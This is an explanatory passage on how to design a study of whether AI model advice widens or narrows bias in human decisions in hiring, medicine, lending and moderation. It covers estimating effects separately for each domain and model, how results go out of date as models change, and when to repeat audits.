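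A practical study would test three models from different developers in each of four domains: hiring, medicine, lending and headline moderation. Each domain could use a single comparison group of people who decide without advice. The twelve combinations wouldn't be independent, since recruiters, for example, may respond in much the same way to all three models. The study would support a claim about those four domains, but a claim about assisted decisions in general would need at least nine domains, chosen without regard to whether researchers expected to find bias there.

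The study would estimate the change separately for each combination of domain and model, then estimate both the average and how much the true effects vary. If it pooled all the decisions instead, the domain with the most decisions would dominate, and a 4-point widening in hiring could cancel a 4-point narrowing in medicine. If the average is +2 and the standard deviation is 3, the effect in a new setting could plausibly fall anywhere between −4 and +8. Models might then reinforce bias on average, but that average would be a poor guide for a hospital deciding whether to use one.

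The results for particular models would soon be out of date. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, a small Llama model from July 2024 favoured Black applicants by 3.0 points, while a larger one from November 2024 had almost no racial gap. Across the models they tested, those more favourable to White applicants also tended to be more favourable to men, so an update could change several gaps at once. A study that took a year to plan, run and publish might describe a model that few employers still used.

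Including models with different gaps would keep the findings useful for longer. Researchers could then estimate how the assisted gap changes with the model gap, and use that relationship to predict a new model's effect from an audit alone. They should repeat the audit with every major release and the full experiment whenever the predicted effect would change the verdict. Because reliance may also change as people get used to better models, a smaller test with recruiters every year or two would be worthwhile even if the predicted effect would not change the verdict.
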